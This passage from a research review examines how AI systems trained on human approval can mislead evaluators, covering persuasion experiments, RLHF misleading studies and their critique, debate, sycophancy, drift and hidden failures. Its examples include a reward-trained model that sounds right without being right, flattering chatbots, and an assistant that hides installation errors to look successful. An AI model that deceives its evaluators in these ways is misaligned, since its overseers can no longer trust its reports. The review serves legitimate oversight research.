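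In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and falls only when people find out that the adviser was wrong.

People may act on advice they say they distrust. Participants who had received feedback rated an adviser that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but 61% followed it on a question they were unsure about. They could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. An evaluator who can't tell the difference either might report a deliberate deception as an ordinary bug.

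These effects are much larger than usual. Similar experiments tend to move people by 5 to 15 pp, whereas some groups here became up to 48 points more confident in the adviser's answer. Jones and colleagues offer several explanations:

- The adviser always disagreed in the last conversation, so everyone had room to move. In earlier conversations without feedback, where it disagreed only half the time, the average change was 23 points.
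- In the first two experiments, the last question was one that participants were unsure about.
- Participants earned nothing for correct answers, so they had less reason to be careful.
- The adviser appeared as a neutral helper, not as a debater.
- The questions were about facts and reasoning, on which people may defer to an AI more readily than on politics.

The data support the first two explanations, but the others are untested. Low confidence cannot be the whole reason, because conversations still moved people an average of 39 points away from correct answers they had been confident in.

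Confidence did help people tell good arguments from bad ones. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% sure of their answer were about as easy to move towards a falsehood as towards the truth. When they were 90% sure, arguments for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than arguments for a falsehood. But participants were that sure of only 21% of their answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Evaluators who judge material outside their field will often be unsure of their answers.

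### After training on human approval

In both of these studies, the AI had instructions to mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval could produce misleading answers without such instructions. Theirs was the first direct test with people doing an evaluator's job.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge which answer was right. The freelancers could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct judgments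 and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, and another on people's judgments of answers to similar reading questions. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, which roughly imitated how their evaluators checked code.

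| Task | All judgments wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 points more often. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent as much time as before. When the researchers trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

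Later work has disputed how far this applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the original study's code. In the reading task, the reward models never received the story. The model in training received only a small part of it, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so in those cases it could only learn to sound right.

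Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, the opposite of the original result. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore also depend on the older model.

They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, although about a third of its prompts had also been cut short. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the dispute, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team argues that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates real evaluators, who don't have time to check everything.

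The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about people's judgment less. Evaluators who had the source in front of them and money at stake still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained to sound right. The new results also suggest that honesty may be the easiest way for a model to score well if it can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it. The risk of misleading answers is greater on questions that are too hard for the model and too slow for an evaluator to check.

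### One adviser or two

Researchers have tried to help judges through debate, in which two equally capable AI advisers defend opposite answers and the judge picks one. Debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. For comparison, the experiments also test a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time while the judge asks questions.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used skilled human debaters to stand in for future AI systems. The debaters had read a science fiction story that the judge had not, so the judge had to rely on their arguments and on short quotations that the software verified. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with AI debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker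 AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and real scientific topics, such as the dangers of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), with no text hidden from the judges.

| Experiment | Judges on their own | After one adviser | After two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Close to guessing | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
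| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, two advisers | 41% | – | 58% |

In the two reading experiments, adding an opponent to the single adviser cut judges' errors by nearly half. But when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than a single adviser. Even with human debaters, 46% of the judges' mistakes came after the honest debater failed to use an important argument or piece of evidence.

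The 2026 result is weaker than it looks. The debate group improved significantly, but it started 10 points below the other group, so some of its gain may be a recovery from a chance low. The reported percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 judges. With groups of that size, the final difference of 9 points has a 95% interval of about −6 to 24, so there may be no advantage. Carro and colleagues note that debate also did not consistently help in earlier work when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. Debate's success in the reading experiments may therefore come partly from the verified quotations.

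Results were more favourable in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which reports that human judges assessed disputed factual claims more accurately after a debate (70.1% correct) than after advice from a single adviser.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were in tests with AI judges. The judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as two opposing debaters did, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more. If people respond in the same way, more persuasive AI is a danger mainly when no one argues the other side.

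Ordinary labelling can resemble either arrangement. An evaluator comparing two answers that disagree sees both sides, although neither answer responds to the other. But if one model wrote both answers, they may share a mistake, and then the evaluator in effect has only one adviser.

### Time, sources, expertise and feedback

Having the source helps only if there is time to use it. Readers with the full story and no time limit get about 89% of the hard reading questions right, according to earlier work that Khan and colleagues cite. Wen's evaluators also had the passage, but they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. They had three minutes, and the passage takes about 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the two groups answered different questions and only Wen's evaluators read an AI's arguments. None of these studies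 gave similar evaluators different time limits and compared the results.

There is little evidence on whether expertise protects people from persuasion. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability gave better initial answers but were no harder to persuade afterwards. Students who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade, but in the Talk2AI project such people reported being influenced more. Only 3% of the students' ratings of their own knowledge were "advanced", so the experiments barely test how a physicist would respond to a bad argument about physics.

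The evidence for feedback is stronger because the researchers assigned it at random, but their participants were all undergraduates at one American university. A developer could give evaluators similar feedback by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows and telling them when they get one wrong. That would show them how reliable the AI is on questions the developer can check, but the AI may be more or less reliable on the others.

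Combining several people's judgments also seems promising. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Having judges discuss the question together added nothing. Discarding unsure judgments also helped. Accuracy was 61% overall, but 74% among judgments made with at least 75% confidence. Relying on confidence might fail against a system trained on approval, because in Wen's reading task, evaluators became more likely to accept wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with RLHF.

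Khan's judges were the closest to professional evaluators. They came from Pareto, a data-labelling platform, and the researchers trained 30 of them and kept the 21 who did best in a trial phase. Wen's freelancers had relevant skills but only a short introduction to the task. Michael's judges were mostly university debaters and members of the research team, who learned the right answer after every debate. The quiz and the 2026 debate experiment used Prolific volunteers. An opposing voice is therefore the only aid these studies tested directly on trained annotators, and those annotators were judging short stories without access to the text. None of the studies observed a developer's own evaluators at their usual work, with their guidelines, deadlines and months of practice.

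## Does an AI need to change evaluators' beliefs, or only to exploit them?

An AI that argues people into a wrong answer has to overcome their existing beliefs. But many people already hold some false beliefs, and agreeing with those is often easier.

Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks two versions of a chatbot how to treat one. The first explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on viruses. This answer wins approval only if it changes the evaluator's mind. The second recommends antibiotics. It exploits the evaluator's belief, meaning that it wins approval by fitting what the evaluator already thinks.

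Resistance to persuasion is no defence against this, and it can make matters worse. If a share m of evaluators hold the false belief, the honest answer persuades a share c of them, and everyone else prefers it anyway, the honest answer gets

(1 − m) + m × c

of the votes. With m at 60% and c at 20%, that is 52%. If the same people were harder to persuade, so that c was only 5%, the honest answer would get 43% and training would favour the false one.

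An AI can also reliably exploit a firm false belief that an evaluator already holds. Someone the AI has persuaded may return to their earlier view, but an evaluator whose misconception lasts for years will keep approving answers that match it, so training has many chances to reinforce those answers. The evidence that persuasion is weak or short-lived does not affect this.

The system does need some clue to what evaluators believe. It can safely guess that they hold a widespread misconception, and in other cases it can infer their belief from the question.

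### Agreement in preference data

The first detailed evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the two answers' scores written as

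α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃,

where φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are level, and α is how strongly evaluators reward that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

All else equal, a single feature changed the chance that evaluators preferred an answer by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Evaluators also rewarded truthfulness. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward model score 0.24 higher than the other answer's, and strong optimization can magnify that gap.

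In another test, users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and Sharma and colleagues compared replies that corrected the user with convincing replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above agreeing replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so evaluators who shared the mistake would probably have done worse.

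More recent measurements make the bias look smaller and less uniform. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grade how far answers in three public datasets agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's share of wins when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
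| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column follows from the other two. The answers were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs, which were the most common kind in all three datasets.

Agreeing with a user is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also separated the claims by whether they were valid. When users made valid factual claims in HH-RLHF, evaluators chose the more agreeable answer 14.5 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was only 3.4 points. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points for valid factual claims and 23.4 points for invalid moral or relationship claims, so voters strongly rewarded agreement with the latter. In Community Alignment, which collected judgments from people in five countries to study differences in values, the gap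 for those invalid claims was −2.3 points.

These results weaken the idea that people simply reward flattery. But a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

The results may differ between the datasets because the evaluators had different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters ask their own questions and pick the reply they like, whereas Community Alignment's instructions may have encouraged people to think more about values. The datasets also contain different questions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

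Knowing more about the user makes exploitation easier. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### Confidence, length and rhetoric

Evaluators also have beliefs about what a good answer looks like. They may expect a correct answer to sound confident and a careful one to be long, and a system can satisfy those expectations without being correct or careful.

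People judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, according to work by Hosking and colleagues cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026). The same review mentions that automatic evaluators built to imitate human judgment favour longer responses. This can be dangerous in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with scores on the criteria most important for safety. Answers failed much more often on longer case descriptions, yet they still rarely advised urgent care or declined to answer.

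Other cues have nothing to do with the content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that a faster reply may seem more reliable and that an answer's opening words can have too much influence. It says many such biases are ordinary tendencies of human judgment and therefore hard to remove during data collection.

Most of this evidence is correlational, and longer answers are sometimes better. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote only one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or place an anchoring claim early. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for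 naming the culprit.

The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was distinguishable from zero on its own. The longer arguments also included an extra reason, so they differed in more than style.

The rewrites were also atypical, because the researchers kept a version only if it had swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off. So 8.6 points is a poor estimate of what ordinary jargon or padding does, but a more realistic guide to what an optimizer would do, since an optimizer also keeps whatever works. Every debate included an opponent, so having someone argue the other side does not remove the problem.

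### When evaluators see only part of the work

An evaluator may also reason sensibly and still reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see everything the AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The evaluator sees only the log and has to guess from it what happened.

With some invented numbers, suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a failed one costs 5 because it leaves the computer in a mess, and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. An attempt succeeds a quarter of the time. When the log shows neither success nor an error, the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so a clean log earns 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The average values are then:

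| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the computer alone | 0 | −1 |
| Tries, and shows any errors | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | −1.25 | 1.75 |

The best course is to leave the computer alone, but training on the evaluator's judgments favours trying anyway and hiding the errors. The assistant gains without changing the evaluator's mind about anything, because the evaluator, when unsure, judges a clean log favourably.

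In general, if s is what the system did, o is what the evaluator saw and B(s | o) is the evaluator's belief about s after seeing o, the evaluator judges the work by its expected value,

sum over s of B(s | o) × value(s).

Training then maximizes how good the work looks under B. Lang and colleagues studied cases where the system's actions fully determine what the evaluator sees. They prove that if this training produces a system that falls short of the best behaviour, the system must do at least one of two things: make evaluators overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best system's, or sacrifice some real quality to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with needless detail.

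The proof assumes unlimited data and evaluators who choose according to a Bradley-Terry formula. Real evaluators don't fit that formula exactly, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Preferences with nothing behind them

In the cases so far, the evaluator already had a belief for the system to exploit. But on unfamiliar questions, people may have no settled view and form one from whatever comes to mind when asked. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. The standard example is a medical treatment that people choose more often when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

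Ghafouri and colleagues found similar effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

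These inconsistencies did not cancel out. People with above-average inconsistency rated requests 13.2 points less harmful than everyone else did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests.

This result shows that a harm label can depend on whether the evaluators had a stable view, but it does not prove that the new verdicts were right. People can be consistently too strict, and the researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Some inconsistency may also be carelessness, although it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

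A system could exploit such preferences by controlling what comes to mind when evaluators judge an answer. In another dataset, the same person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. An answer that began by stressing the need to hear both sides might lead people to see it as balanced. Nobody tested this, but an optimizer could find such an opening by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's psychology.

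This falls between persuasion and exploiting a belief, because the answer helps create the judgment on which its reward depends. Waiting for the influence to fade would not help much either. An evaluator whose political opinion has shifted may return to the old one, but one with no earlier opinion to return to will form another judgment from whatever is prominent the next time.

### Can exploiting a belief also change it?

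Agreement could make people surer of what they already think, so exploiting a belief would also strengthen it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). Some people imagined being in a dispute where most Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply about it. Others talked with an AI about a real dispute of their own. The replies either endorsed the person's behaviour or criticized it.

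People who received endorsement rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source 6% to 9% more. Many described the flattering AI as objective or fair. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to their judgments of the dispute.

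There was no neutral reply for comparison, so the criticism may have lowered people's confidence as much as the flattery raised it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, can better separate the effects of flattery and criticism. It reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, a control group talked with the AI about cats and dogs, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot about subjects such as gun control made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeing chatbot had the opposite effects. People saw the flattering chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased.

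This conflicts with Sevi and Mekik's finding that GPT-4 could weaken people's confidence but not strengthen it. Rathje's third experiment suggests an explanation. One-sided facts made views more extreme, whereas validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An AI that only praises a person's opinion may win approval without changing that opinion, but one that also supplies favourable evidence can strengthen it.

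A perfectly logical person could fall for the second kind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models someone who updates their beliefs correctly but doesn't realise that the AI is choosing evidence to confirm them. Suppose this person is 60% sure of something, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the AI offers five supporting facts that each seem to double the odds. The person ends up at 48 to 1, or 98% sure. But if the AI would have found five supporting facts whether or not the belief was true, those facts aren't evidence for it, and the person should still be 60% sure.

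Making chatbots more flattering than they already are may have little added effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policies with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy first, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the standard one 60% and the most flattering one 9%.

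People nevertheless rated the accurate version below the standard one by 0.8 points out of 5 for respect, 0.6 for satisfaction and 0.5 for trust. The flattering versions scored no higher than the standard one. People changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no detectable difference between versions, but they lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the accurate version, compared with 3.6% with the standard one.

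So an optimizer may gain little approval by making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable, but it would lose approval by making the chatbot more willing to disagree. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accurate version expressed it. If people disliked the way it was expressed, a developer could fix the problem without giving up accuracy.

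All of these experiments measured views straight after the conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues provide longer-term evidence in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, whose five studies included one that lasted three weeks. Flattering AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. This lasting effect was on users' personal lives, and evaluators judging a stranger's question have much less at stake.

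### Measuring and correcting a fixed bias

An optimist can accept that AI systems exploit evaluators and still consider this less dangerous than changing them, because a fixed bias can be measured and removed. Suppose evaluators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, length adds ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the longer answer's score, so the developer can subtract that amount. A system may exploit a fixed bias more and more, but this doesn't make the bias larger. If the bias doesn't change, the same correction will work next year, whereas if the AI were changing the evaluators, each correction would soon be out of date.

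Developers already have several ways to do this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how evaluators treat valid and invalid claims, then rebalancing the data before training. The large differences between datasets also suggest that recruiting other evaluators or changing their instructions can help. Sharma and colleagues got more truthful answers by adding an explicit request for truthfulness to the conversations the reward model scored, although a judge that always preferred the truth did much better.

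Some biases arise only when the reward model is trained on people's judgments, and these are easier to find. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered answers to make them vaguer, longer, more flattering, more structured or heavier in jargon, then compared reward models' choices with people's. By its measure, the mismatch was over 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure. A developer can correct such errors by going back to the human judgments.

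Hidden behaviour is harder to correct for. Lang and colleagues show that a developer can sometimes recover the true value of the system's work by modelling what evaluators can see and what they infer from it. In other cases, two different sets of values would lead evaluators to make exactly the same choices, so the developer could not distinguish them with more feedback and would have to show evaluators more of the work.

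### When every evaluator shares the bias

All these corrections require a standard to check the evaluators' judgments against. In the example about length, the developer had to know that the two answers were equally good. For the belief about antibiotics, the standard is medical evidence. But on a moral question or an unsettled scientific one, the evaluators' judgment may be the only standard available, and then the developer can't tell a bias that all the evaluators share from the right answer.

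The usual quality check can even favour such a bias. Developers often treat agreement between evaluators as a sign of good labels. If each evaluator independently picks the honest answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

When 60% of evaluators pick the honest answer, two of them agree 52% of the time. If a common misconception cuts that share to 10%, they agree 82% of the time, so the labels look more reliable. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about biases from shared working conditions.

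Comparing two groups of evaluators reveals only the biases on which they differ. Comparing Chatbot Arena with Community Alignment revealed a preference for agreement with bad moral claims because people in the second dataset did not share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared reward models with people, a method that cannot reveal biases they share.

AI judges share several human biases, so they are not an independent standard either, and they can pick up new biases from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an AI judge whose grading rules either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it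 in others.

The same difficulty affects measurements of sycophancy. An AI decided which of the users' claims were valid, and its overall verdicts matched those of human labellers about 92% of the time. If the AI and the labellers shared a false belief, the analysis would have counted agreement with that belief as appropriate.

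## Do evaluators' standards drift over months of labelling?

Corrections for a fixed bias may stop working if evaluators change over months of labelling. Evaluator drift is a change over time in how the same evaluator, or the same pool of evaluators, judges the same output. When labels change although the answers haven't, there are several possible reasons:

- Random inconsistency: people contradict themselves, but in no particular direction.
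- Fatigue: people get tired or bored and take less care, then recover after a rest.
- A moving standard: people come to expect more, or less, of every answer.
- Movement towards the AI: people come to judge as the system does, or to prefer what it writes.

An AI reshapes its evaluators only if their standards drift towards the AI. Other kinds of drift can still damage the feedback signal, and a developer could easily mistake one kind for another.

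### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The longest record of people judging the same AI systems comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two answers and can vote for either one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed, either dated versions that companies promise not to alter or models whose parameters anyone can download.

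For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all fourteen. Overall, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in these pairs, with about five months between the earlier and later votes.

A changing crowd of voters does not explain this. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month when Chen and colleagues compared each voter only with themselves. When they compared the same voter on the same pair of models, it rose by 2.30 points, although only 11,642 votes allowed that comparison. Newcomers were stricter too. For each month later that people arrived, their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". (The public data identify voters by network address,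 so one "voter" may sometimes be several people.)

Any shift towards harder questions does not fully explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, and 1.30 points on easy English questions. Hidden changes in how companies ran the models don't seem to be responsible, since the rise also appeared among downloadable models and among models whose answers stayed about the same length. Changes to the website's design did not account for it either.

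### A rising threshold

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. A voter sees answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a threshold T, the lowest quality they will accept. They vote "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < T,

and otherwise vote for the better answer. Suppose the answers are worth 5 and 7. With a threshold of 6, the voter picks the second answer. With a threshold of 8, they reject both, although they still think the second is better.

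If only the threshold rises, voters who pick an answer should keep preferring the stronger model about as often as before. That happened in 2024, when 92% of the votes were cast. The stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes for one answer or the other, and its share had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Over the seven months of 2024 data, the interval for the total change in that share runs from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen by several points in 2023, but few people were voting then and the site had few models.

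The model does not guarantee a flat share. If nearly all the votes that turned into "both are bad" had been wins for the stronger model, its share of the remaining votes would have fallen. But the result counts against fatigue or carelessness as the main cause, because careless voters would pick the stronger model less often. The votes don't show whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely, since someone who notices more flaws will also reject more answers.

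The most likely reason for the rise is that AI improved and people got used to it. By August 2024, the average model on the site had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site had barely moved, from 19.4% to 20.6%. Voters seem to have raised their expectations about as fast as the models improved. People were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so a single impressive answer was not enough to raise their expectations. But the models' average quality rose almost in a straight line over time, so we can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

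This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI systems were teaching people to approve of them. Tastes could still have changed, because voters might have come to like one model's style and dislike another's, and the two changes could cancel in an average over thousands of pairs. Voters also judged more than 100 models from many developers, so no single optimizer had the chance to shape them as it might shape a company's own evaluators.

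### Which labels a moving standard affects

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. If an evaluator becomes stricter and marks every answer down by the same amount c, the difference is

(r_A − c) − (r_B − c) = r_A − r_B,

so the chance of choosing A stays the same. Training on choices between two answers is therefore largely safe from a standard that rises equally for all answers. Ratings out of ten, thumbs-up buttons and pass-or-fail labels are not. A developer who pools such labels from 2023 and 2024 is mixing two standards, and one who compares this month's approval rate with last year's could conclude that an unchanged model has got worse.

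The remedy for drift is to keep some fixed reference pairs among the material that people judge. Suppose "both are bad" votes on these pairs rise from 15% in spring to 23% in autumn, when a new model's pairs get 25%. By the spring standard, the new model's figure would be about 17%.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the votes on pairs that did. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They suggest that saved answers to saved prompts would be a better reference, because a frozen model still faces new questions. They also advise publishing the unadjusted figures, since people's needs may really have grown.

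### Inconsistency and fatigue

Evaluators' labels can also change even when their standards and tastes haven't. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 short texts, for example as offensive or not, and then labelled them again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent person did so 81.5% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so labels should change less often on ordinary material.

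To see what a figure like this means, imagine an evaluator who chooses between two labels and gives their usual answer with probability u, independently each time. Two of their labels match with probability

u² + (1 − u)².

This equals 74.2% when u is about 85%. An evaluator who reverses a quarter of their labels may therefore be giving an unusual answer only about 15% of the time. Over many labels, such errors largely cancel out unless something like the framing of an answer pushes them all the same way.

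Researchers rarely check whether annotators' standards drift. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. In two of those studies, researchers varied the delay before people labelled an item again, and consistency fell as the delay grew in both. The annotators' standards may have drifted, or they may just have remembered their first answers less well.

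Fatigue is easier to see when one group works for weeks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over roughly ten weeks. Their agreement score fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means the share of tweets on which two students agreed fell from about 94% to 68%.

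The students also gave the same label several times in a row more often. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, with a clear increase for two of the three students. Long runs can be a sign that people have stopped reading carefully. But speed does not explain the falling agreement, because most of the speed-up came before agreement fell sharply.

The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework spread the labelling out in later batches. Since the gaps were longest when the students were most tired, we can't tell from the data whether the gaps or the tiredness mattered more. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may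 also have been working side by side. We also can't tell from falling agreement whether anyone's standard had moved in a consistent direction.

Serious lapses within one sitting seem rare. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked at records of 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy averaged 94.9%. Only 18 people lost more than 10 points between the first and second halves of the session, and chance alone would produce one or two such drops among people of average accuracy. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks, so those checks miss some lapses.

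Harder work may tire people more. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but 72% in the late morning.

### Stress as a possible cause

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that tired evaluators mostly make scattered errors, but distressed ones might all err in the same direction. They predict that evaluators under long strain will increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice.

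The strain could come from reading prompts about abuse or self-harm while comparing answers. If so, evaluators' preferences should shift within a session as such prompts become more common. The strain could also carry over from other jobs, such as moderating violent content, in which case their preferences should shift after a change of assignment.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on either. They propose an audit that would give models 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and some neutral, and measure how quickly and strongly the replies offer comfort. A pilot would compare three training stages of one openly available model. Even a clear result would show only that the model's style varies with the subject, which might be because, for example, its developers wanted a comforting model. To link the style to strain on evaluators, researchers would need records of what each evaluator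 had read and chosen over time, and companies keep those records private.

If the hypothesis is right, working conditions rather than the AI would have changed the evaluators, and training would then have copied the change.

### Learning an AI's mistakes

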